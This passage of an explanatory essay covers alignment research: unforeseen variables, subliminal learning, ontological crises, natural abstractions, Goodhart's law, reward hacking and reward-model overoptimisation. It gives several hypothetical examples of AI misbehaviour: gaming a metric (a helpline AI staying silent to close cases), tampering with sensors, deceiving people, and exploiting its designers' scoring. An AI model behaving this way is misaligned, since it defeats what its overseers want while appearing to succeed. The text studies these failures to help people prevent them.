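Electrical engineers know about coupling between neighbouring parts, but the rules of digital design let them ignore it. The search did not follow those rules. People could identify the cells that mattered without being sure how they worked. Six years later, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) could still say only that the timing "possibly" relied on stray capacitance, the small charge that builds up between parts of a circuit.

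Bird and Layzell reported a stranger case that was easier to explain. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors and without the capacitors that normally set the timing. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Early attempts failed, so he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was noise. Ten of 20 runs reached the target frequency to within 1%. But some high-scoring circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating steadily. These signals stayed stable enough during each two-millisecond test to score well. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

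Everyone in the laboratory knew about radio waves, but nobody had counted them as an input to the experiment. Other circuits relied on the oscilloscope that Layzell used to measure them, and failed when he unplugged it. He suspected that the oscilloscope gave current a path to ground. Adding an equivalent resistance to a simulation made the simulated circuit work, which supported his explanation. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

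Bird and Layzell argue that a search confined to a simulation could not have discovered the radio, because a simulation contains only the influences that its designers put in. This suggests that letting a system experiment only in simulation could be a safeguard, but its results may not hold in the real world. When the researchers simulated the successful oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected to find, the simulated versions did not oscillate. A simulation also has faults that its designers don't know about, like those that let the AIs crash their games.

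### What medical images contain

The evolved circuits used physical effects that their designers had ignored. Neural networks later detected information in medical images that specialists did not know was there.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients, hoping to estimate risk factors for heart disease without a blood test. On new patients, the networks estimated age to within 3.3 years on average. They also identified sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that given one man's retina and one woman's, they would pick the man's about 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The result depends on the patients, however. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the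 wild*, reached only 0.80 with photographs from a more varied clinical population.

Nobody knew which features of a retinal photograph revealed a patient's sex. Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that most influenced each prediction. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but they did not show which features there a doctor should look for.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on a few thousand images to tell male from female retinas, then used pictures of its workings to suggest 14 possible differences between the two. Nine held up on a first set of new images, and five of those held up on a second. In male eyes, for example, the blood vessels had more branches and the area around the optic disc was darker.

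They then tested whether people could use these differences. Shown a male and a female retina side by side, 26 ophthalmologists picked the male one 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, they reached 65.9%. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved by about the same amount, so the ophthalmologists' experience had not helped.

Because the AUC also measures success on pairs, the two kinds of result are roughly comparable. The trained ophthalmologists did about as well as Delavari and colleagues' network, which scored between 0.66 and 0.73, but much worse than Poplin and colleagues' networks, which scored 0.97 after learning from hundreds of times as many images. People could recognise part of the signal once someone had shown it to them, but they still missed most of it.

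How networks detect race in medical images has been harder to explain. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally thought impossible. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms, and they kept working on data from other hospitals.

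The researchers then tried to find the cause. A model trained on age, sex, disease and body build, without the images, reached only 0.65. When they removed the information about bone density, the networks still did well. The networks also still worked when the researchers filtered the X-rays until a person could no longer make out any anatomy. Most single patches covering a ninth of an image were nearly as informative as the whole. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature that accounted for the result.

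A later paper, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), suggests that part of the signal comes from how hospitals take the images rather than from the patient's body. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate and carried over poorly between institutions. These predictions seemed to rely on other patient characteristics that differ, on average, between racial groups.

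A network may pick up this information without being trained to. An earlier version of the race study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues' *Reading Race* (2021), took a network trained only to detect disease, froze what it had learned and added a new final layer, which predicted race with an AUC of 0.86. This shows that the information was available inside the network, but not that the network used it to make diagnoses. If it did, a radiologist looking at the same X-ray could not tell. The possibility matters because the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 671 AI-enabled devices for radiology by May 2024, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

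A hospital can check whether a network misses more disease in Black patients without knowing how the network detects race. The hospital only needs to know that race might matter, and to have a record of each patient's race and eventual diagnosis. So it helps to know that a variable exists, even when nobody can see it. If nobody had thought of the variable, the records would have no column for it, and the hospital could not make the comparison.

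### Concepts people can learn, and signals they cannot see

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to learn from, and became stronger than any human. Its knowledge could therefore include ideas that no player had thought of. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for extracting such concepts from AlphaZero's network and finding chess positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all four got better at solving positions of the same kind.

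This is the most encouraging of these cases, because people could learn at least some of what AlphaZero had discovered. But the sample was four of the best players in the world, in a game whose rules they knew completely. The method also selects for concepts that people can learn, so it does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they cannot learn.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that training data can carry traits that people cannot recognise by looking at it. They instructed one language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, which never mentioned owls. They then trained a second model, which had started from the same weights, on those lists alone. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. When the first model had learned to behave badly, the second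 learned to as well, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had started from different weights. That suggests the numbers carry small traces of the first model's weights, which affect only a model built in nearly the same way, rather than a hidden message about owls that a reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start from the same weights, training one of them by a small enough step to imitate the other's outputs moves it toward the other, whatever the outputs are about.

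Developers who train a successor on text written by its predecessor could pass on traits in this way, and reading the text would not reveal them. But now that the effect is known, developers can track which model wrote the data and test the successor's behavior instead of relying on a filter.

### Do experiments leave time to react?

One reply is that discovering a new variable takes time, an argument Luuk (2026) develops in detail in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. An AI may suspect that some unknown reaction would be useful, but it has to test the idea before relying on it, and greater intelligence does not speed up the physical processes being tested. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A superintelligence would also start with the knowledge of its time, as Archimedes did, and he could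 not have arrived at relativity by thinking harder.

Luuk models research as a series of tests. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of all the ideas are productive, the chance that the next test succeeds is

β + (1 − β)*r*.

Suppose one idea in ten is productive. A researcher with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91% of tests and one with β = 0.1 in 19%, so the first makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, this advantage grows, but it never exceeds 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. (The slow and fast cases also differed somewhat in difficulty.)

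The delay is real, but the limit on the advantage follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. In the model, a better researcher chooses better ideas but can't design one test that answers ten questions, or notice that an old experiment has already answered one. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

Poplin and colleagues needed no new experiments on patients, because clinics had already taken the photographs, some of them a decade earlier. Delavari and colleagues checked their 14 ideas against images already in a hospital's database. Where people have stored data they do not fully understand, a system may find and confirm a new variable as fast as it can compute.

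Slow experiments help only if someone is monitoring them. Thompson's search tested about 250,000 circuits at five seconds each, and he spent the two to three weeks it took on another project. An experiment may also cause the harm itself, as the Castle Bravo nuclear test did when it showed that lithium-7 could increase a bomb's yield.

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the broader case for relying on time to react. People have usually allowed new technologies and dealt with problems as they appeared, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Nielsen considers this the best sceptical answer to fears about advanced AI and expects it to work well in the short term. This approach fails if dangerous capabilities arrive faster than institutions can adapt, and more capable AI could speed up the discovery of those capabilities without helping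 institutions adapt faster.

Luuk accepts that the argument is weakest for software, where a test may take seconds and thousands can run at once. Anthropic had a group of AI agents work on an open research problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed and ran their own experiments and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours. But their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so even in software a discovery may need slower and more expensive tests before it is useful.

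Mathematics needs no experiments. Luuk points out that finding a proof still takes time and that a theorem gives nobody power over the physical world until someone builds something with it. But applying some theorems only requires running a program. A fast method of factoring large numbers would break widely used encryption as soon as someone ran it on existing computers.

For these cases, Luuk recommends restoring the delay by requiring an independent approval or a physical key before a system can take certain actions. In the simulations, approvals cut the more intelligent digital agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because an agent that wastes little time on bad ideas spends most of its time waiting. This would work for actions that people already know are dangerous. For other actions, somebody has to decide what needs approval and what the approver should check. Training can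 help with some checks, as when a short lesson teaches an ophthalmologist to see a little more in a retina. But an approver could study the numbers written by the owl-loving model at length and find nothing, so it would be more useful to check which model wrote them.

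## What happens to a goal when the system's model of the world changes

A system that discovers a new variable may have to change its ontology, the set of things and states it uses to represent the world. If its goal refers to things that are missing from the new ontology, the goal no longer ranks the outcomes the system is choosing between.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, it can't work out how good any state is.

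Mathematically, the goal is a utility function *U* that assigns a number to every state in the old ontology. *U* assigns no number to new states, which is different from assigning them zero. The agent cannot compare plans until something supplies the missing values.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which remain the same kind of thing whatever the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world, and an agent that values readings may tamper with whatever produces them. He instead translates the goal into the terms of the agent's new model.

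### Translating the old goal

De Blanc's method applies to small models with a fixed number of states. The agent acts, the world moves to another state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the state. The old and new models share the same actions and readings, which makes it possible to match their states:

1. Start with a guess at a map φ from new states to old ones. Each new state gets weights over the old states that add up to one. Guess a second map in the other direction.
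2. Pick a new state and an action. Translate the state into the old model, predict the result of the action there, and translate the prediction back. Compare it with the new model's own prediction. Then do the same starting from the old model.
3. Compare the sensor readings that the two models predict for matching states.
4. Adjust both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible. (De Blanc measures mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)
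5. Value each new state *s* by the old states *o* that it maps to: *U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) *U*(*o*).

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believed the corridor had four squares, and its goal was to stand at the right end. It could sense whether it was at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learned that there were five squares. The best map from ten runs matched each end to the same end and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. Only the right-hand square received a value of 1, so the agent would still go to the right end.

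The result is less reassuring if the goal is to stand on the third square. In the old corridor, that square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the longer corridor, these are different squares. De Blanc's map gives a value of 1 to the square one step from the right and about 0.5 to the square two steps from the left. But a programmer who cared about the distance from the left would have written the same utility function. The method uses only the numbers, which don't include the reason for wanting the agent on that square.

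A different map can also change what the agent does. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond", worth 1, and "no diamond", worth 0. In the new model, material A matches "diamond" with weight 0.7 and "no diamond" with weight 0.3, so its value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Material B matches "diamond" with weight 0.6, so its value is 0.6 and the agent makes A. Now suppose another map fits the two models nearly as well, but gives A a weight of 0.5 and leaves B at 0.6. The agent makes B, although neither the world nor the original goal has changed. This could easily happen, since de Blanc's search found different maps from different starting points.

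The weight of 0.7 measures how closely A resembles diamond in its effects on the agent's predictions. It is not a probability, since the agent may be certain that it has made A. Yet the formula values A exactly as much as a 70% chance of perfect diamond. A jeweller who wanted diamonds might think a 70% resemblance was worth nothing. The map also leaves out any property of A that doesn't affect the match. If A is slightly radioactive in a way the agent's sensors do not detect, its value is still 0.7.

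De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, but a successor's may differ. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm when changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems.

### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

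The ontology identification problem is how to connect a goal to a system's model of the world when nobody knows what that model will look like. The encyclopedia entry *ontology identification* explains it with an imaginary machine that has unlimited computing power and one goal, to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems exact because the machine only has to count carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

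One design would let the machine consider every program that might predict the signal from its webcam. The best program presumably contains some representation of the world, but the programmers would not know where in it to look for diamonds. They could make pictures of diamonds the goal, but then the machine could show pictures to its own webcam.

Suppose instead that the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They let the machine consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, so that they can write a rule for counting carbon. The machine then sees the results of quantum experiments. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would count those. The machine can't consider this idea, so its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling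 the webcam. It would try to make diamonds in the world outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what it would then do in our world.

An agent with a fixed prior, meaning a fixed set of hypotheses and starting probabilities, never has an ontological crisis. It reinterprets whatever it observes in its old terms, so its utility function always applies. This is a fair reply to de Blanc, who assumes that the agent replaces one ontology with another. But the programmers wanted real diamonds, and a fixed prior doesn't guarantee that the goal still refers to them.

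Others see ontology change as part of a broader problem. Today's AI systems learn from examples and extend what they learn to new cases, rather than using a table of values that someone wrote for every state. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. He calls this the value generalization problem. It can arise without any change of ontology, as when an AI trained to open chests kept collecting keys it did not need. A system that extends its goal well to many unfamiliar cases may also cope with a new ontology. Developers can test how a system handles unfamiliar cases, but success with familiar concepts is weaker evidence of how it will behave when the concepts themselves change.

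The diamond machine could run into the same difficulty long before it discovered any new physics, just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### What people's values refer to

People's own goals have the same weakness. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that people value latent variables, things they infer rather than observe, such as trees or another person's happiness. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and they care about strangers they will never meet. But a latent variable belongs to a person's model of the world and may have no exact counterpart in a better model. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, these variables correspond to.

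An AI whose goal is to help people will therefore make their mistakes if it uses their model of the world, but the things they value may not appear in its own model.

Abram Demski illustrates this with depression in a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce each other, though people often talk about it as a single hidden cause. If people could understand only the single-cause version, an AI that tracked all the separate problems and had no variable for depression should be able to treat it better than they could. But if the AI's goal were to make people believe that depression had gone, it might just deceive them.

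Demski suggests that the AI should use whatever model people would judge to track depression better than their own, much as a patient might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's assessment over her own. This is more promising than looking for the closest match between two models, because people's own standards decide what counts as an improvement. But people would have to be able to recognise a better model, which would be hard at Conitzer's third level, where AI thinks about the world in a fundamentally different way.

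Even people who fully accept a new model may not know what to value in it. Demski imagines a community that explains its moral rules, including honesty and not murdering relatives, as ways to keep its ancestors' ghosts happy. Its members then learn that ghosts don't exist. They could keep the rules and drop the explanation, drop every rule that depended on it, or try to work out which rules they would have come to hold anyway. An AI might correctly predict their first reaction, but they might not trust that reaction themselves.

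The AI could ask people what to do whenever it is unclear how its goal translates into the new model, but *ontology identification* points out that it would also need a definition of the people to ask. If that definition describes them in terms of carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields, the AI may not be able to find them.

### Do different systems arrive at the same concepts?

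This problem would be easier if capable systems tended to arrive at the concepts people already use. Wentworth thinks they often will. Even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree tells you something about the others. Researchers call such concepts natural abstractions.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one agent can be sure that a concept it uses is also in another agent's model. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about one piece of the gas from the details of another, well-separated piece (mediation). You can also work out the temperature from either piece alone (redundancy). A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

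Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the gas but explain it with different hidden variables, both of which satisfy mediation. Bob's variable must then include anything the two pieces have in common. Since the temperature can be read from either piece, Bob's variable determines it. The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob might use the complete state of one piece as his variable, so Alice can be sure of recovering her variable from his only if each piece alone is enough to determine hers.

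The result holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. But some situations have no natural latent, and happiness may meet the conditions far less closely than temperature does. The proof also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree about the observations in question. It shows only that a translation exists, and finding that translation inside a trained network is part of the separate problem of eliciting what a model knows.

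Evidence from trained networks is mixed. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, so researchers can check whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text.

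Some of the best evidence for convergence comes from networks that work with similar kinds of data. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method that translates one text model's representations into another's without matched examples. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. But on structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information, so two models can look alike because they omit the same information.

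Image and language models match less closely. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found the ten nearest neighbours of each item in a set of captioned pictures, using an image model for the pictures and a language model for the captions. The two lists overlapped by 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 pictures, but by only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car, whereas among millions of pictures the image model may pick a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of each collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The models seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently.

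Researchers also disagree about how to measure convergence. Large networks can look alike by chance, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared each score with scores from shuffled pairs. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items were neighbours. In response, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that the agreement extends to the tree of links that joins the whole collection, though much less to exact distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the links the trees share simply join an item to its nearest neighbour. It also showed that the shuffling correction can itself remove a trend, and concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

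A system can also predict accurately without using familiar concepts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that predicted planets' orbits accurately. When the researchers trained it further to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) improved the way the network handled positions, then varied how much of an orbit it received as input. The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had, when given a long stretch of the orbit, but represented forces, as Newton had, when given only the last few positions. The planets' motion was the same in both cases, so a design choice determined whether a goal about forces would have matched something the network represented directly.

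For now, it seems reasonable to expect capable systems to share many of people's broad categories, at least for familiar things. That would help a system recognise ordinary diamonds, but much less so borderline cases, which a system under heavy optimisation pressure may be more likely to produce.

### When a translation needs a value judgement

Once the diamond machine learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. No measurement can settle whether it counts, because that depends on what the diamonds are for. *ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds, but minds have parts, and chimpanzees have some of those parts. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities also means deciding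 how much chimpanzees matter.

Doctors have already had to make a decision like this about death. For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody had to decide which of them "dead" referred to. Mechanical ventilators can now supply oxygen so that a patient's heart keeps beating after the brain has permanently stopped working.

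Suppose a hospital's AI has to follow a rule written before ventilators existed, "never remove the heart of a living patient". Ventilators can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working, so "has a beating heart" and "might wake up" no longer describe the same patients. The AI can learn from better physiology exactly which functions have stopped, but not which of those two descriptions the rule was meant to protect. Many countries' laws now treat the permanent loss of all brain function as death, but some religious communities do not, even when they accept the doctors' findings about the patient's brain.

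## Optimising an incomplete goal

A goal can fail because people disagree about what its words mean, as religious communities and hospitals may disagree about "living". It can also fail when everyone agrees on the meaning, because it leaves out something that matters. A system that pursues such an incomplete goal may do well for a while and then make things worse.

### The best option nobody considered

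A designer who sets a goal usually has some way of achieving it in mind. Suppose a helpline manager rewards an AI for closing cases because the best way she can think of to close a case is to solve the caller's problem. The AI considers more options and finds that it can close cases faster by staying silent until the phone system hangs up. Staying silent is an unforeseen maximum, meaning an option that scores highest of those the AI considers but that the designer never considered and would not want.

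Suppose a system optimises a proxy *U* in place of the intended goal *V*. Option *a* has the highest *U* among the options the designer considers, and *b* has the highest *U* among the larger set the system considers. This is a problem when *V*(*b*) is far below *V*(*a*). The designer could check every option she considered and find nothing wrong with *U*, because *b* isn't one of them.

In a 2009 talk, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should try to keep getting better at compressing the data from its sensors. He expected this to lead to science and art, since anyone who finds a pattern in data can describe the data more briefly. But an AI could score much higher by encrypting long strings of zeros, so that they looked random, and then revealing the key to itself. Each string would immediately compress to almost nothing. People easily miss a worthless option like this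 because they look for good ways to reach a goal.

A successor with new abilities also has more options than its predecessor. After another round of self-improvement, a different option may therefore score highest on a goal that worked well throughout testing, even though the goal's wording hasn't changed. The manager can add a penalty for silence, but that only blocks the trick she has already seen.

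### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that optimising an incomplete goal can do unlimited damage. A small example shows how.

Suppose the helpline AI has ten hours to divide between getting through calls (*x* hours) and checking that the repairs worked (*y* hours), so *x* + *y* = 10. The manager's proxy counts only *x*, but her true utility is ln *x* + ln *y*. She therefore wants some time spent on both, and each extra hour of either is worth less to her than the one before.

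| Speed (*x*, the proxy) | Care (*y*) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The proxy rises with every row of the table. True utility rises with it until *x* = 5, then falls, and by *x* = 9 it is back to its starting value. As *y* approaches zero, true utility falls without limit. The last few minutes of care are worth a great deal to the manager, but the AI gives them up for a tiny gain in speed.

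In the general model, people care about a set of attributes, and the AI's goal includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that for any such goal, continued optimisation eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, however low. The result depends on several assumptions, and changing the example shows the effect of each.

The harm occurs only if the attributes compete for something scarce. If the AI could speed up calls without taking time from care, the manager would lose nothing. Each further sacrifice of one attribute for the other must also be worse than the last. If her true utility were *x* + *y*, it would be 10 whatever the AI did. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. A rule that reserved one hour for care would limit the harm by keeping utility from falling below 2.20. Finally, the AI must keep pursuing the same goal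 to the end, since an AI that stopped at *x* = 5 would have done exactly what the manager wanted.

Time, money and attention are usually scarce, and most people value variety, so the first two assumptions often hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When they simulated it with a goal that included only two of these four, true utility eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two they chose.

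They also prove that two remedies work within the model. One is to make the AI hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But this requires a way to protect attributes the designers may never have thought of, such as the caller's speech rhythm. The other is to keep changing the goal. When *x* = 1, an extra hour of speed is worth about nine times as much as an extra hour of care, so "maximise speed" is a good instruction for now, but the manager has to withdraw it by the time *x* reaches 5. This remedy works only if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes things slowly enough for her to react and lets her change its goal. She must also be able to tell how much she currently cares about each attribute, including any she left out of the goal.

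### Four ways a measure can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now the usual name for the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

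Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose the number of cases an operator closes is the number of problems she solves plus luck, and that the two vary equally. An operator who closes 20 more cases than average was probably lucky as well as good, so the manager should expect her to have solved only 10 more problems than average. The manager can correct for this by discounting high scores, and should still expect the operator with the highest count to have solved the most problems. This kind of noise makes optimisation less useful but not harmful.

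Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the measure outside the range people have observed. Among ordinary calls, the shorter ones may be the ones where the operator found the fault quickly. A three-second call is so far outside the ordinary range that this pattern no longer holds. Careful statistics on ordinary calls would not reveal this, because none of them lasted three seconds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this failure as harder to anticipate than noise, because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

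In causal failure, someone changes the measure without changing what it was meant to indicate. For example, even if satisfied callers tend to hang up first, getting callers to hang up first does not make them satisfied.

Adversarial failure involves a second agent with its own goal. If the helpline pays a contractor for each closed case, the contractor may open three cases for one fault. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which officials offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. An AI that understands how its designers score it could cause this kind of failure, and the first three kinds would give it opportunities to do so.

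### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

The safest proxy would be one that could never rise while performance on the intended goal fell. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and show that it almost never exists.

They compare policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The simplest version of their proof uses a policy that chooses at random:

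1. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree about which policy is best and which is worst. An AI can mix these two by tossing a weighted coin at the start and following one or the other. If it follows the best policy 60% of the time, its average score is 60% of the way from worst to best on both measures.
2. Take another policy that is 80% of the way up by the true reward but only 40% of the way up by the proxy.
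3. Switching from this policy to the 60% mixture raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable.
4. The same thing happens whenever a policy's two percentages differ, because some mixture lies between them. An unhackable proxy must therefore rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

The only exception is a proxy (or a true reward) that gives every policy the same score, which leaves nothing to optimise. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to AIs that cannot make a random choice at the start. It also holds if the AI considers only policies whose proxy scores are close to the highest.

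An unhackable proxy is easier to find if the AI can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. Suppose the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen. If the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, the proxy is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy score while lowering the owner's. But the proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 points a day on the proxy and 1 for the owner. Cleaning only the attic, on a random nine days out of ten, earns an average of 0.9 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy score and leaves the owner worse off. Language models choose their words at random, so they are closer to the second case.

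A proxy can be hackable under the theorem's definition without leading to any hacking. The definition counts any pair of policies that the two measures rank differently, including pairs that no training process would ever reach. It also treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for these reasons.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more loosely. It starts from a proxy that tracks the true reward reasonably well when the system follows some reference policy, such as its current behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, optimising a proxy repaired with feedback does at least as well as the reference policy, which rules out hacking in this sense.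 This guarantee is weaker than unhackability, because the true reward could still rise and then fall part of the way back, but it may be enough for many purposes.

### When more optimisation starts to hurt

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training pushes this score higher.

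Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and called its score the gold reward. They used its judgements on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy's favourite wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The measure of optimisation was *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised system's answers and the original's. If the original system's gold reward counts as zero, these formulas fit the results:

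- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α describes the early gain and β the damage that builds up later. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. At that point, training has produced no net gain in gold reward, although the proxy's score is higher than ever.

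Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits newer methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The decline therefore does not depend on having a separate reward model.

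Larger reward models and more data both reduced the damage, and making the optimised model larger did not increase it. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring about successors, but it compares only two models, both weak by today's standards. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold once systems are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

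How far can developers safely go with a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with. The limit rises very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which doubles the useful divergence but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Formulas of this kind fitted the experiments closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

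These curves show that people can sometimes predict where optimisation stops helping. But in both sets of experiments the researchers could measure the true reward with a model. Gao and colleagues point out that real people introduce a second gap, between the answers they prefer and what they want. A person may prefer a confident wrong answer, and neither formula accounts for the resulting harm.

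### Why rare errors matter

Two proxies that are equally accurate on average can behave very differently when strongly optimised. Suppose a proxy score is the true value plus an error. A search for very high scores will find options with a very high true value, a very large error, or both. Which it finds depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how quickly extreme true values and extreme errors become rare.

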